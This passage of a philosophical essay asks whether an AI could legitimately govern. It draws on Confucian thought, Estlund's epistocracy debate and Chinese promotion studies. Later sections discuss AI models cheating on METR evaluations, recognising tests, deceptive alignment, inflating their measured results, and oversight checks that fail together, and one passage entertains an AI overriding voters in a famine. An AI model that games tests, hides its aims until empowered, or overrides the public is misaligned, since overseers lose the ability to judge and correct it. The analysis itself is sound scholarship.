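Confucians could hold that good service is enough to qualify for office. On that view, an AI that reliably served people better than human officials would have a claim to office, whether or not it had feelings. Bai's view seems especially open to this conclusion, because he justifies meritocrats' power only by its benefits. An upper house of AIs that did more for the worst off would pass the test he sets for human meritocrats.

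According to Jeffrey, Bai thinks the dangers of new technology make it more important that only the "morally fit" govern. But on an instrumental view, moral fitness matters because of what it does for people. Bai could point out that his elected lower house would remain, so the AIs would only share power, or doubt that the AIs would keep serving people well. These are reasons to be careful, but neither excludes an AI in principle.

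Confucians could instead hold that a ruler must feel compassion. Merit would then include more than ability and results, and a kind but less capable person might have a better claim to rule than a machine that would save more lives. That view fits the tradition, which has always valued virtue alongside ability. Tan also finds support in early Confucian texts for limiting the role of merit when it leads to inequalities that cause suffering, prevent some groups from cultivating themselves or damage social relations.

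The requirement is more awkward for Bell, because he judges elections by their consequences. If a ruler's inner life can outweigh better results, a democrat can ask why citizens' equal standing can't outweigh them too.

Requiring compassion might also exclude machines only for a time, since Bell allows that they may become more like humans. If a machine had feelings, Bell and Wang would lose their main reason for treating it as a tool, as would a follower of Mencius for thinking it unfit to rule, leaving only the fear of losing control as an objection.

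### Ruling as a relationship

The best Confucian reply is that ruling is a relationship, not a service that anything could provide as long as the results were good. Ruler and minister form one of the five relationships at the centre of Confucian ethics, along with parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger siblings, and friends. Each has duties to the other, so ministers should criticize a ruler who does wrong, and the ruler should listen. The relationship requires compassion, so it is not arbitrary to require compassion of a ruler as well as competence. On this view, a machine that supplied food and order but could not take part in the relationship would be closer to useful infrastructure than to a good ruler.

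This reply does not require people to keep every machine as a servant. Angle would judge hierarchies by whether they involve care, reciprocity and growth. He draws on the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai, who described the whole cosmos in terms of kinship. Angle also has some sympathy with the complaint that modern societies treat dependence as a kind of illness. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AIs as possible companions or friends.

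Zhu applies Bell and Wang's practical test of whether a technology helps people fulfil their roles towards one another. A self-driving car passes if it gives the driver time to talk to a parent, while a robot that takes over all of a family's caring duties fails. By the same test, an AI that prepared budgets so that ministers could spend more time in flooded villages would pass, but one that left ministers with nothing to do would fail. Losing their political role might still be bearable, since the political theorist Joseph Chan, whom Kim cites, argues that people can become good by Confucian standards without taking part in politics.

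A relational view can also favour AI rule. Zhu discusses the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks that a robot's moral status depends on how it appears to people when they deal with it, not on what it is like inside. On this view, if citizens criticized an AI ruler and it changed course in response, they would have little reason to deny that they had a real relationship with it. To exclude the AI, a Confucian has to add that a ruler must actually care, which brings back the second half of the dilemma. The reply is also hardest to accept when the stakes are highest. A Confucian who appealed to the value of human relationships to defend a human government that let people starve, when an AI would have fed them, would sound much like King Hui.

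The relational reply fits an AI minister better than an AI king. Mencius knew that most rulers inherited their thrones and had little talent, so he gave responsibility for the people's welfare to virtuous ministers, who would advise and criticize while the king made the final decision. An AI could do much of that work without ruling anyone. But when King Tang's grandson Tai Jia governed badly, his minister Yi Yin banished him and restored him only after he had reformed. A student asked Mencius whether other ministers could do the same, and he answered that they could if they had Yi Yin's intentions, but that otherwise it would be usurpation.

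## The objection that competence gives no right to rule

Mencius held that a minister could banish a bad king if the minister had Yi Yin's intentions. Many modern philosophers would deny that good intentions or superior wisdom give anyone that right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which discusses who should choose the values that AI systems follow, separates two kinds of complaint about leaving this choice to experts. Some complaints are about consequences, such as worse inequality. Others, such as the complaint that experts would be imposing their values on everyone else, apply even if the consequences are good. If an AI ruler were wise and wholly benevolent, only the second kind of complaint could still count against it.

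### Why being right does not make anyone the boss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund defends his rejection of the authority tenet by arguing that inferring authority from superior knowledge is a fallacy, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy." Anyone can ask the expert, "what makes you boss?" *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Brennan's example of a nutritionist, who may not force a healthy diet on anybody. The example shows only that knowledge sometimes fails to justify power, because a diet mainly affects the person who eats it, whereas a bad law also harms people who opposed it.

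Caplan finds the question less compelling. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he writes that "because I know best", when true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

Under Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, the state may not impose its basic arrangements on people without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. Qualified views exclude crazy ones but include many mistaken ones. The requirement concerns what people could accept, so a government does not fail it merely because some citizens stubbornly refuse.

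Suppose a country gives every university graduate a second vote because graduates understand policy better. A critic can grant that education helps and still share Ingham and Wiens's worry that hidden biases cancel out the benefit. That worry may be wrong or impossible to test, but it isn't crazy, so the case for extra votes is not acceptable to all qualified points of view. On Estlund's view, the graduates therefore have no right to the extra votes, even if those votes would have made the laws more just.

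Caplan suspects that this defence of democracy is close to circular. Whoever decides which views are qualified largely decides the result, and if only people committed to equal votes qualify, democracy wins by definition. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund notes that one of these four other critics calls a key feature of the requirement a "stipulation" and another finds the argument for it "very modest".

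Viehoff rejects rule by experts without using the requirement. He argues that the only plausible reason to give experts authority is to make up for other people's unreliability. Expert authority can't do this if obeying the experts raises much the same problems. For example, a voter too prejudiced to judge an immigration policy may also be too prejudiced to judge which immigration expert to obey. *Estlund on Epistocracy* adds a more practical objection, that the available options may depend on who chooses. People might keep to a water-rationing scheme they had voted for but evade a better one that an expert imposed.

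In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter argues against Estlund that expertise can ground political authority. She thinks people still need to hold one another accountable, because politics often raises complex questions on which nobody has robust enough expertise. This disagreement matters little while all the candidates are human. But if an AI had the missing expertise, Peter's reason for accountability would be much weaker, while Estlund's requirement would still apply.

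### Whether anyone could reasonably reject a demonstrably better AI

Suppose an AI governs a province for twenty years and, by every official measure, does better than the elected governments of neighbouring provinces. One citizen might doubt that the measures capture what matters, since crime may have fallen because the AI watches everyone. Another might suspect that the AI will behave well only until it has more power. Neither view is crazy, so under Estlund's requirement the AI has no right to extend its rule to the whole country.

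Suppose that new evidence removes both doubts, and everyone who examines it carefully can see that the AI governs better and will continue to do so. The argument against the graduates no longer works, because it depended on a doubt that nobody can now reasonably have. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly concludes that if AI shared out the burdens and benefits of living together better than human institutions do, refusing to use it would be hard to justify, as long as everyone affected had good reason to accept its outputs.

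A citizen could also concede that the AI is better and still object to living under it. Many people think it matters who decides, as well as what they decide, and that isn't a crazy view either. If the view counts as qualified, the AI fails the requirement however good the evidence that it is better. But if one such objection is enough for failure, the requirement is very hard to meet, and democracy may not meet it either.

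### Mulligan's argument that the test defeats democracy

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, the philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objection also rules out democracy. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection of this kind is sound only if it does not rule out every plausible form of government. Anarchists would reject the constraint, but Estlund is not an anarchist, so Mulligan only has to show that people could reasonably make the same complaint about democracy.

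Mulligan extends the suspicion about graduates to voters in general. Large groups may be wise, as the jury theorem suggests, but voters may share biases that cancel out this advantage. He cites Caplan's evidence that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, and studies finding that Barack Obama lost a significant number of votes in 2008 because of racism. A reasonable suspicion of bias would therefore be enough to reject democracy too, if it were enough to reject epistocracy.

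Estlund would even allow an objection based on a bias that nobody can describe but that people infer from the history of privileged groups ruling over others. Mulligan replies that the same reasoning applies to American democracy, which has wrongly denied the vote to black people, women, Native Americans and young adults. One could infer from that history that it is now damaging itself by wrongly excluding some other group that nobody has yet identified. Mulligan considers this a bad argument but thinks Estlund is committed to it.

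Estlund's defence is that equal voting is the default. Unequal votes subject some people "formally and permanently" to the rule of others, so they need an extra justification that majority rule does not. Mulligan answers that American federal agencies already issue binding rules without having to obey the citizens affected. He adds that if coercion is what needs justifying, the default should be no government at all. His point about agencies is weak, because citizens elect the president who appoints agency heads and the senators who confirm them. His point about coercion is better, but it doesn't fully answer Estlund's comparison, because democracy and epistocracy both coerce people and only epistocracy also ranks them. Whether the ranking needs a special justification depends on how much equal standing matters.

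Mulligan sees three ways out: to accept that no government is legitimate, to give up justifying power by what everyone could reasonably accept, or to define "reasonable" more strictly. He prefers the last, and would require objections to rest on evidence. Critics of an AI would then need more than a vague suspicion, such as a test in which a similar system concealed its aims. But removing an objection to a ruler does not give that ruler a right to rule, and Mulligan grants that he has not shown epistocracy to be justified.

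### Whether rule by a machine makes people inferiors

The philosopher Niko Kolodny bases the case for democracy on people's standing towards one another. As Estlund reconstructs the argument, people have a right against broad social hierarchy, and undemocratic rule either is such a hierarchy or produces one. Epistocracy is undemocratic, so people have a right against it. On this argument, the rulers' wisdom does not justify epistocracy, because being ruled by superiors is what makes everyone else inferior.

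Estlund describes the equality at stake as symmetrical subjection, in which no one has legal power over anyone who lacks the same power over them. People in a democracy are still subject to others' power, since a majority can tax or punish those it outvoted. Estlund thinks everyone remains subject to everyone else and that the symmetry may help to justify this, while Viehoff hopes to show that a proper democracy involves no subjection at all. Some unequal votes leave the symmetry intact. If engineers had two votes each on street names, they would have more influence than other people but no power over them, whereas two votes each on speed limits would give them power over every other driver.

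An unelected AI would break the symmetry in both of the ways Estlund distinguishes. Citizens would have no power over the law, and the AI would not be subject to the laws it made. For example, it would set speed limits but never drive. Formally, it would have the position of a monarch who is above the law.

Kolodny, however, looks for "something further" that makes a formal hierarchy objectionable, and finds it in how hierarchy affects people who share a social setting and experience the attitudes that come with it. Members of a human elite may live in better neighbourhoods, look down on other citizens and marry their children into other ruling families, but an AI does none of these things. Citizens would also remain one another's equals, perhaps more so than in a democracy where rich donors have privileged access to politicians. Kolodny's complaint would therefore be much weaker against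 an AI than against a human elite, unless a human class formed around the machine, such as the engineers who maintained it.

Citizens who are equally subordinate have no complaint about one another, but they may still have one about their ruler. Slaves of the same master are equals, but that doesn't excuse the master. This complaint fits the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination. In the version Estlund quotes, one agent or agency dominates another person in a choice to the extent that it has a power to interfere which that person does not control. The definition doesn't mention class or contempt, so a machine could dominate people, and so could a kind ruler who never misused the power. A defender of AI rule could reply that a perfectly aligned AI, unlike a kind master, could not change its mind. That would make the AI's power less like a master's, but the AI would still decide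 what people's interests required, and they could not overrule it.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that deferring to a superintelligent system would undermine people's self-respect, which rests partly on seeing themselves as sources of valid claims. This loss might not be easier to bear if everyone shared it. How serious it would be is partly a psychological question. People seem to cope with losing to computers at chess, though chess programs have no authority over how people live.

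Even if people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, it may have exceptions. Estlund compares it with the right against paternalism (interference with people's choices for their own good). That right lapses when someone's competence is below a threshold and interference would prevent serious enough mistakes, as with young children. The right to an equal vote may lapse in the same way, which would explain why children cannot vote.

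A highly capable AI would not necessarily bring all adults under this exception, even if they were as incompetent as children in comparison. Estlund points out that nobody may interfere with a fairly competent adult merely because they could make a better choice than that adult would. If the analogy with voters holds, the exception depends on whether the electorate falls below the threshold of competence, and the arrival of a better ruler does not change that. Estlund also notes that the analogy is imperfect, because voters help to rule other people, so their claim to make their own mistakes is far weaker than a person's claim to run their own life. The threshold for voters could therefore be higher.

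### A people's record of moral achievement

Donahue's own objection to AI rule is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. The objection applies however good the AI's decisions are.

In 1833, after decades of campaigns and mass petitions, Britain's Parliament passed a law abolishing slavery in most of the empire. If a wise AI had governed Britain and freed the slaves by decree, they would have been just as free, but the British public could not have counted abolition among its achievements. People could still have been kind or given money to charity as individuals, but they could not have acted together to right a wrong their own country was committing.

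The same example shows how much harm can be done before such an achievement. Parliament acted only after British traders and planters had profited from slavery for generations, and a wise AI would have ended it much sooner. The people who suffered from the delay had no part in the politics that eventually ended slavery, so they had little reason to value the opportunity to end it that way. The objection is more persuasive when the people who would suffer from mistakes would also share the credit for success, as when a country decides how to divide the work of caring for its old people.

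A people can also have a moral record without making every decision itself. Donahue treats his objection as a guide to using digital technology in politics, however good that technology becomes at finding correct decisions. The objection seems compatible with letting an AI manage the electricity grid, or even draft laws, as long as the public still makes enough decisions of real moral importance.

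### Informed authorization

Slater thinks that an AI like Landru, which gives people the policies they would want if fully informed, still lacks their authorization. He compares it to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking their employer. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if they would have ordered the same furniture a week later. If the employer has told the assistant to make such decisions, the assistant does no wrong, but the employer may still feel that something is missing.

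Slater thinks the missing element is autonomy. He adopts the philosopher Ben Colburn's account, in which autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision in a way that makes them responsible for how their lives go. Slater extends this to societies, arguing that a society's laws should result from its own choices and that it should be responsible for the consequences.

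This puts two conditions on authorization. First, it must be regular, because autonomy is a feature of a whole life, not of a single moment. Slater doesn't say how often people must vote, but he requires more than an occasional say, so a referendum on Landru every fifty years would probably not be enough. Second, it must be informed, so the public needs access to the reasons for choosing a policy over its alternatives. An AI whose reasoning nobody could follow would fail this condition. Not every citizen has to understand the reasons, because those who do can explain them to others. Slater mentions a model from Ireland, where a citizens' assembly set the question for a referendum on abortion. An AI could likewise propose a law, explain it and leave the public to vote on it.

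Estlund's work suggests a limit to this argument. Even if a society were a single agent that governed itself, its members would not each be governing themselves, because a person who loses a vote is still under other people's power. So authorization might make a law the public's own without making it the law of each person who has to obey it.

The demand for information also needs a realistic standard. Few voters could explain the reasons for most of their country's laws, so existing democracies would fail a strict standard, much as Mulligan says they would fail Estlund's requirement. On Slater's looser standard, an AI that gave clear and honest explanations might do better than many ministers.

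### An AI that wins a free election

Suppose an AI runs for president against several human candidates and wins 70 per cent of the vote in a free election. Its term lasts four years, a legislature and courts limit its powers, and voters can remove it.

Like Alexander's Claude 10, this AI gets its power from votes, so Estlund's argument about expertise no longer applies. The 30 per cent who distrust it are in the same position as people who distrust any other election winner. They could still object that a machine should not be eligible for office, but they would need a reason other than that expertise does not confer authority.

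Most of the complaint about equal standing disappears as well. Each citizen has had the same say in choosing the president and will have it again in four years. The AI president has powers that ordinary citizens lack, but so does a human president. The remaining asymmetry is that the AI makes laws it does not live under. This is objectionable in a monarch partly because a monarch can gain from the exemption, for example by imposing taxes without paying them. An AI with no interests of its own would gain nothing from being exempt.

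Donahue's objection still partly holds. If voters chose the AI because it promised to end child poverty, and kept pressing it to do so, they could claim some credit. But if they chose it so that they would no longer have to think about such questions, they have made one decision and left few others to their successors. The same is true of voters who leave everything to an able human president, though in that case at least one fellow citizen has done the work.

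An AI could meet Slater's conditions, but not by winning a single election. It would have to keep explaining its policies and face the voters again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* doubts that later elections would mean much. Legitimate power depends on conditional authorization among relative equals, and if people believe that a ruler is superintelligent, none of them will feel qualified to oppose it. Their authorization would then become unconditional in practice. This is a real danger, but it isn't inevitable. Patients who cannot assess a doctor's reasoning still change doctors when a treatment fails, and rival candidates could use other AI systems to look for flaws in the ruling AI's policies.

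The case changes if the same 70 per cent vote to make the AI president for ever. Estlund mentions an old puzzle about whether democracy is required even if voters would decide against it. If the right against asymmetrical subjection belongs to each person, a majority cannot give it up for the other 30 per cent or for people not yet born. After the vote, the AI would also no longer meet Slater's condition of regular authorization. Both objections therefore apply to an irremovable AI even if it was freely elected.

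### How much good government each objection would give up

Anyone who rejects an unelected AI that would govern better has to accept worse government. Estlund finds the same difficulty in every argument from equality, including his own. Whether the argument is about avoiding social hierarchy or about acceptability to all qualified views, a critic can ask why that matters more than fairer laws. Estlund sees two answers, and democrats can use both. One is that equality matters more than the improvement, and the other is that democracy already makes good enough decisions for the improvement to be small.

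The second answer is easier to give if the democracy is well advised. Suppose an unelected AI would prevent 10,000 early deaths a year that the present government fails to prevent. If the AI only advised the government, which took most of its advice, it might prevent 9,000 of them. Refusing to let the AI rule would then lead to 1,000 more early deaths a year, which is still many but far fewer than 10,000. If voters could also elect the AI, these additional deaths would continue only as long as they chose not to elect it.

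The objections differ in how great a sacrifice they could justify. The second column of the table gives the result of the election test, and the third gives a rough judgment of how great that sacrifice could be.

| Objection | Against an elected, removable AI | Loss it could justify to avoid an unelected AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable to all qualified views | Fails | Potentially large while reasonable doubts remain, but little once evidence removes them |
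| Equal standing | Mostly fails | Substantial while the electorate is reasonably competent, but not a disaster |
| Collective moral achievement | Survives in part | Small where mistakes cost lives or basic rights |
| Informed authorization | Fails if the AI explains itself and regularly faces re-election | The benefits of policies that informed voters turn down, short of serious injustice to others |

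None of these objections plausibly rules out government by the most competent in every case. Estlund tentatively suggests that a follower of Rawls might allow one injustice only to prevent a worse one, in which case epistocracy could in principle be morally preferable to democracy. This might justify letting an AI system take over food distribution against the voters' wishes if their government was about to cause a famine, but it would not justify leaving the system in charge after the danger had passed.

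## Whether the most competent ruler can be identified

Finding the most competent ruler requires a test of merit and someone to apply it, and both can fail. The test may reward candidates who manipulate it, and the examiners may prefer a candidate who is useful to them. China offers evidence on both problems. Its ruling party chooses national leaders without competitive elections, often from people who have governed provinces, so researchers can compare provincial leaders' records with their later careers.

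### Growth and promotion in China

Each of China's 31 provinces has a governor, who heads its government, and a higher-ranking party secretary. The Politburo Standing Committee, the seven or nine people at the top of the Communist Party, decides which of them to promote. Provincial leaders have a lot of discretion over economic policy, so researchers usually measure their performance by their province's economic growth.

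Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied turnover among top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. The effect on promotion was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in growth (a measure of how much it typically varies) raised the probability of promotion by 1.8 percentage points.

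Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, however, found no evidence that strong growth earned officials a higher party rank at any of the party congresses since China's economic reforms began. They built a biographical database of the party's Central Committee, from which the Politburo draws its members, and used a statistical method for estimating ranks that outsiders can only partly observe. Ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting provincial revenue all played substantial roles in officials' rank. This study measured party rank and the other measured promotion, so both results could be correct.

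A third possibility is that growth helps some officials much more than others. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014), in *Political Selection in China*, tested this with the careers of 187 provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the party or government, at the same time, as a current member of the Standing Committee. Their model, in simplified form, is:

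P = αC + β(G − Ḡ) + γC(G − Ḡ) + controls

P is 1 if the leader wins promotion that year and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if he is connected. G is his province's average growth since he took office, and Ḡ is the average for the whole sample, 11.4%. The controls account for the province, the year and the leader's time in office. If γ is positive, good growth helps connected leaders more than unconnected ones.

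When they left out the interaction, connected leaders were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be promoted in a given year. The average promotion rate was about 7%. The estimated effect of growth was close to Li and Zhou's but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Including the interaction gives the following differences in the chance of promotion, relative to an unconnected leader with average growth.

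| Leader | Difference in yearly chance of promotion |
|---|---|
| Unconnected, growth one standard deviation above average | +0.8 points |
| Connected, average growth | +3.2 points |
| Connected, growth one standard deviation above average | +9.3 points |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance. The interaction is better supported. The benefit of high growth is 5.3 points larger for connected leaders, which is significant at the 5% level, or at the 10% level after a correction for the small number of provinces. The gap comes almost entirely from the third of leaders with the best growth. Leaders with poor growth were seldom promoted, whether or not they were connected.

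After allowing for differences between provinces and years, Jia and colleagues found no sign that top politicians had helped their friends' provinces grow and then promoted the friends for it. They looked at fiscal transfers, bank lending and permission to open special economic zones. It mattered whether a leader knew someone who currently had a say, but having worked with past or future members of the Standing Committee made no detectable difference.

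### Loyalty as a qualification

A provincial leader who is promoted becomes a close colleague of the people who chose him, and an able colleague can become a rival. Jia and colleagues think this explains their result. Connections make a junior official more likely to be loyal, so senior politicians can promote a talented one without risking their own positions.

Two other explanations fit the data less well. The first is that senior politicians may know more about the ability of former colleagues. Growth figures should then matter less for connected officials, because their patrons have less to learn from them, but in the data these figures matter more. The second is that connected officials may be better at explaining how much of their province's growth was their own doing. That advantage should shrink as an official's record gets longer, but it did not. The effect was also stronger when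 the provincial leader was much younger than his patron. This fits the loyalty explanation, since officials of similar age compete for the same posts.

On this fairly favourable account, patronage allows able people to rise, and the study found tentative evidence that the pattern does not waste talent. But an able official without a patron still loses out. *Meritocracy or Patronage*, which covers provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, is less favourable. It reports that work ties to central leaders improved officials' chances of promotion while economic performance did not, and argues that leaders who need followers to survive political struggles often recruit them at the expense of competence. *Factions in Nondemocracies* likewise reports that faction members had a substantial advantage in promotion, along with signs that the party balances factions against one another.

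The problem can arise outside China too, because whoever selects a ruler has to live with the result and so has a reason to value loyalty as well as merit. A company or government choosing an AI ruler would have the same reason, and might be able to train it to be loyal.

### When candidates report their own results

The evidence for promotion by merit may be better below the provincial level. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) describes the link between growth and an official's position as more robust there, although the effect is not always a promotion. But the economist Wiebe reanalyzed the main papers on prefectures, the level just below provinces. In a summary quoted in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he concludes that their positive findings come from data errors or disappear under reasonable changes to the statistical models. He did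 find some evidence of promotion by merit among county leaders.

Suárez Serrato and Wang found that mayors who reported better results in enforcing the One Child Policy, China's former limit on family size, were more likely to be promoted. Better performance on a measure of the same work that mayors could not manipulate did not predict promotion. So the government seems to have rewarded good reports more than good work. According to the study, this pattern fits better with a government that wanted to promote able people but overestimated how well it could verify their performance than with one that only wanted to look meritocratic.

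This should worry defenders of meritocracy more than favouritism does, because better selectors might curb favouritism, whereas these selectors apparently had the right aim and still chose badly. (The policy also shows that an official can be good at carrying out a goal that many people think wrong.) Officials can manipulate growth figures too. China's statistics bureau checks provincial figures against its own surveys, and Jia and colleagues compared them with satellite measurements of light at night. After allowing for differences between provinces and years, they found a correlation of about 0.1, which is unlikely to be chance but is too weak to rule out substantial exaggeration.

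Accurate figures can also mislead, because part of any result is luck. In Jia and colleagues' model, growth is the sum of the leader's ability and a random term that the leader does not control. Suppose both are normally distributed and luck in a single year varies as much as ability does. If a province grows 3 points faster than average in one year, the best estimate is that its leader's ability accounts for 1.5 of those points. If it averages 3 points above the norm for four years, and each year's luck is independent, the estimate rises to 2.4. A long record therefore helps separate ability from luck, but it does much less to expose a candidate who manipulates the figures, since the manipulation can continue every year.

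### Examinations and lower office for an AI

The AI equivalent of an examination is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. The equivalent of a record in lower office is the AI's performance in deployment, when people use it for real work. Both have advantages over the human versions. Evaluators can give an AI thousands of tasks in a day and, unlike with a human governor, can run the same system repeatedly under slightly different conditions.

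But a candidate can make a test of its competence unreliable by cheating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

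The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest. Giving the model more tasks of the same kind would not close that gap, because it comes from a decision about what should count as success. Someone choosing a ruler has no obviously correct way to make that decision. A model that finds an unintended way to get full marks may have shown considerable intellectual ability, but it has also shown that it will break the rules of a task to get a better score, which is evidence against its trustworthiness. A single score cannot record both the ability and the rule-breaking.

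When evaluators notice a model cheating, they at least have a warning. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and might then behave better than they otherwise would. Safety researchers call it "deceptive alignment" when a model appears aligned during evaluation but pursues different goals in deployment. Deployment is a more realistic test than a benchmark, but it has the same weakness if the model detects that people are watching, or that it has not yet been given the power it seeks.

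### What a successful probation shows

Suppose a country puts 1,000 AI candidates through probation in junior posts. Of these, 900 are trustworthy, and each has a 99% chance of passing, so about 891 pass. The other 100 are untrustworthy.

If the untrustworthy candidates pass only 30% of the time, 30 of them get through. Of the 921 candidates who pass, 891 are trustworthy, so the probation raises confidence in a successful candidate from 90% to 96.7%.

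Now suppose the untrustworthy candidates understand what the probation is for and behave well until it is over, so that 95% of them, or 95 candidates, pass. Of the 986 candidates who pass in total, 891 (90.4%) are trustworthy, so passing is almost no evidence that a candidate can be trusted.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. After a pass, the odds that a candidate is trustworthy are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as likely a trustworthy candidate is to pass as an untrustworthy one. The odds start at 9 to 1. The multiplier is 0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3 if untrustworthy candidates are careless, and 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, if they are strategic. Trustworthy candidates pass at the same rate in both cases, so a probation is informative only if untrustworthy candidates tend to fail it.

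Repeating the probation does far more to screen out careless candidates than strategic ones. The table shows how confident the country should be in a candidate that passes every time, assuming the probations are independent.

| Probations passed | Untrustworthy candidates pass 30% of the time | Untrustworthy candidates pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
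| 10 | Over 99.9% | 93.1% |

Even the right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because a candidate that can recognize one probation as a test can probably recognize the next. Failures are also hard to interpret, because only 5 strategic candidates fail, while 9 trustworthy ones fail through honest mistakes. Most of the candidates the country rejects would therefore have been safe to appoint.

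A better probation would have to make strategic candidates fail more often. Evaluators could try to build tests that a model cannot tell apart from real work, though this gets harder as models get better at noticing small differences. They could also examine a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that these methods now work on commercial models, but that they identify individual features and do not explain whole decisions.

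### Checks that fail together

Governments rarely rely on a single test. An official who fools the examiners may still have to face journalists, auditors and courts, and it is hard to fool all of them. Rost argues that this protection depends on what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and the people they govern. Political theorists have seldom mentioned this condition because human rulers have always met it.

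His main example is a central bank, which is accountable in three ways: it publishes minutes of its meetings, its officials testify to the legislature, and politicians can eventually replace them. If one check is weak, the others can still work. For example, if the minutes are uninformative, legislators can still ask hard questions, and their own economists can help them tell whether the answers make sense.

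Rost expects all three checks to weaken at once for an AI far more capable than its overseers, because each relies on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI independently. They could not follow the records of its reasoning or judge its explanations, and they would not know when it deserved a penalty.

Using several checks helps much more when their failures are independent. Suppose three checks each miss a serious fault 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, all three miss it 10% of the time, a hundred times as often, and a fourth check of the same kind would make no difference.

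Rost gives two reasons why people might be unable to follow a system's reasoning. The first is opacity, where they lack access or the right tools. For example, in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, even though its developer kept the workings secret. People could have understood the program if the developer had disclosed how it worked. The second is incomprehensibility, where people could see every step and still not follow it. Rost expects this from a superhuman AI, because an AI restricted to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage over them.

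That last step needs more argument. Some of an AI's advantage might come from speed, memory and the number of options it can consider, and people could follow each part of such reasoning even if they could never have produced the whole. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. A legislator who could not design a railway timetable could still check that no two trains were due on the same stretch of track at once. Rost grants that if the problem turned out to be opacity, it would be an engineering problem and his assessment would change substantially.

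Overseers could also use other AI systems to examine the ruler. Rost analyses a single AI for simplicity, but allows that several systems with different objectives might check one another. This could restore some independence, but only if the systems really differed. Two models trained on similar data might have the same blind spots, and people who couldn't follow either model would find it hard to tell whether the models were right when they agreed.

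His framework may also seem rigged, since he takes its standards from democratic theory and applies them to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and the sentencing program doing badly on legitimacy. This fairly answers the charge that every expert body would fail, but not the objection of someone who thinks only results matter and would therefore reject several of the standards.

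### Judging a ruler by its results

Sætra suggests that overseers who cannot follow an AI's reasoning might still judge it by its results. Raz's service conception of authority, which Rost considers the most promising route to a legitimate AI ruler, also seems to require only a record of success. Rost points out that people already judge central banks by results, even though a central bank changes the economy they use to judge it.

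Judging rulers by their results works well when the results come quickly and often, and when someone other than the ruler measures them. If an AI sets the timing of a city's traffic lights, residents will know within weeks whether journeys are shorter, and the city can switch back to the old timings for a month to compare. Most of a national government's work is harder to assess.

A ruler can influence the measurements used to judge its competence. An education minister can raise pass rates by making examinations easier, and a highly capable AI might find ways to inflate its results that nobody would notice. Rost sees a regress here. To judge the AI by its results, people need measures that capture what they care about, but the AI may be the only one able to tell whether the measures still do so. The regress is less serious for simple outcomes such as infant deaths, which people can count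 themselves, provided that the AI does not control the count.

Even with perfect measurement, a ruler's record can mislead when decisions take years to show their full effects. Suppose an AI cuts spending on the health of young children. The savings appear in the next budget, but much of the harm appears decades later, when those children are adults. For years, the bad decision would make the AI's record look better. Human officials also have reason to favor quick results. Chinese provincial leaders in Jia and colleagues' sample held a post for 4.3 years on average, so an official hoping for promotion has little reason to start anything that takes ten years to produce benefits.

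Rare outcomes make it even harder to identify the better ruler. If one AI ruler had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another had a 0.1% chance, the first would have an 82% chance of governing for twenty years without a catastrophe, and the second would have a 98% chance. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which of them a country had. To be 95% confident from results alone that the yearly risk was below 1%, people would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the AI would have to stay the same throughout.

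Defenders of AI rule can reply that voters know no more about human candidates. Voters don't observe a president for 300 years before trusting them with nuclear weapons, and politicians also behave better when they want to be elected. If only 60% of human candidates were trustworthy, an AI with a 90.4% chance of being trustworthy might look like the better choice, even though its probation had provided almost no evidence of this.

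The comparison is fair, but it depends on the source of the original 90%. People can use the long history of human governments to estimate how often rulers betray the trust placed in them and how much damage they do. AI rulers have no such history, so any starting figure would be closer to a guess. Someone who starts out 50% confident that an AI candidate is trustworthy should be only 51% confident after it passes the probation, since strategic candidates pass 95% of the time.

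## Whom an AI ruler would serve, and who could remove it

An AI candidate with a 90% chance of being trustworthy still has a 10% chance of serving someone other than the public. Before appointing it, people would want to know whom it might serve instead, and whether they could remove it once they discovered this.

### Corruption without elections

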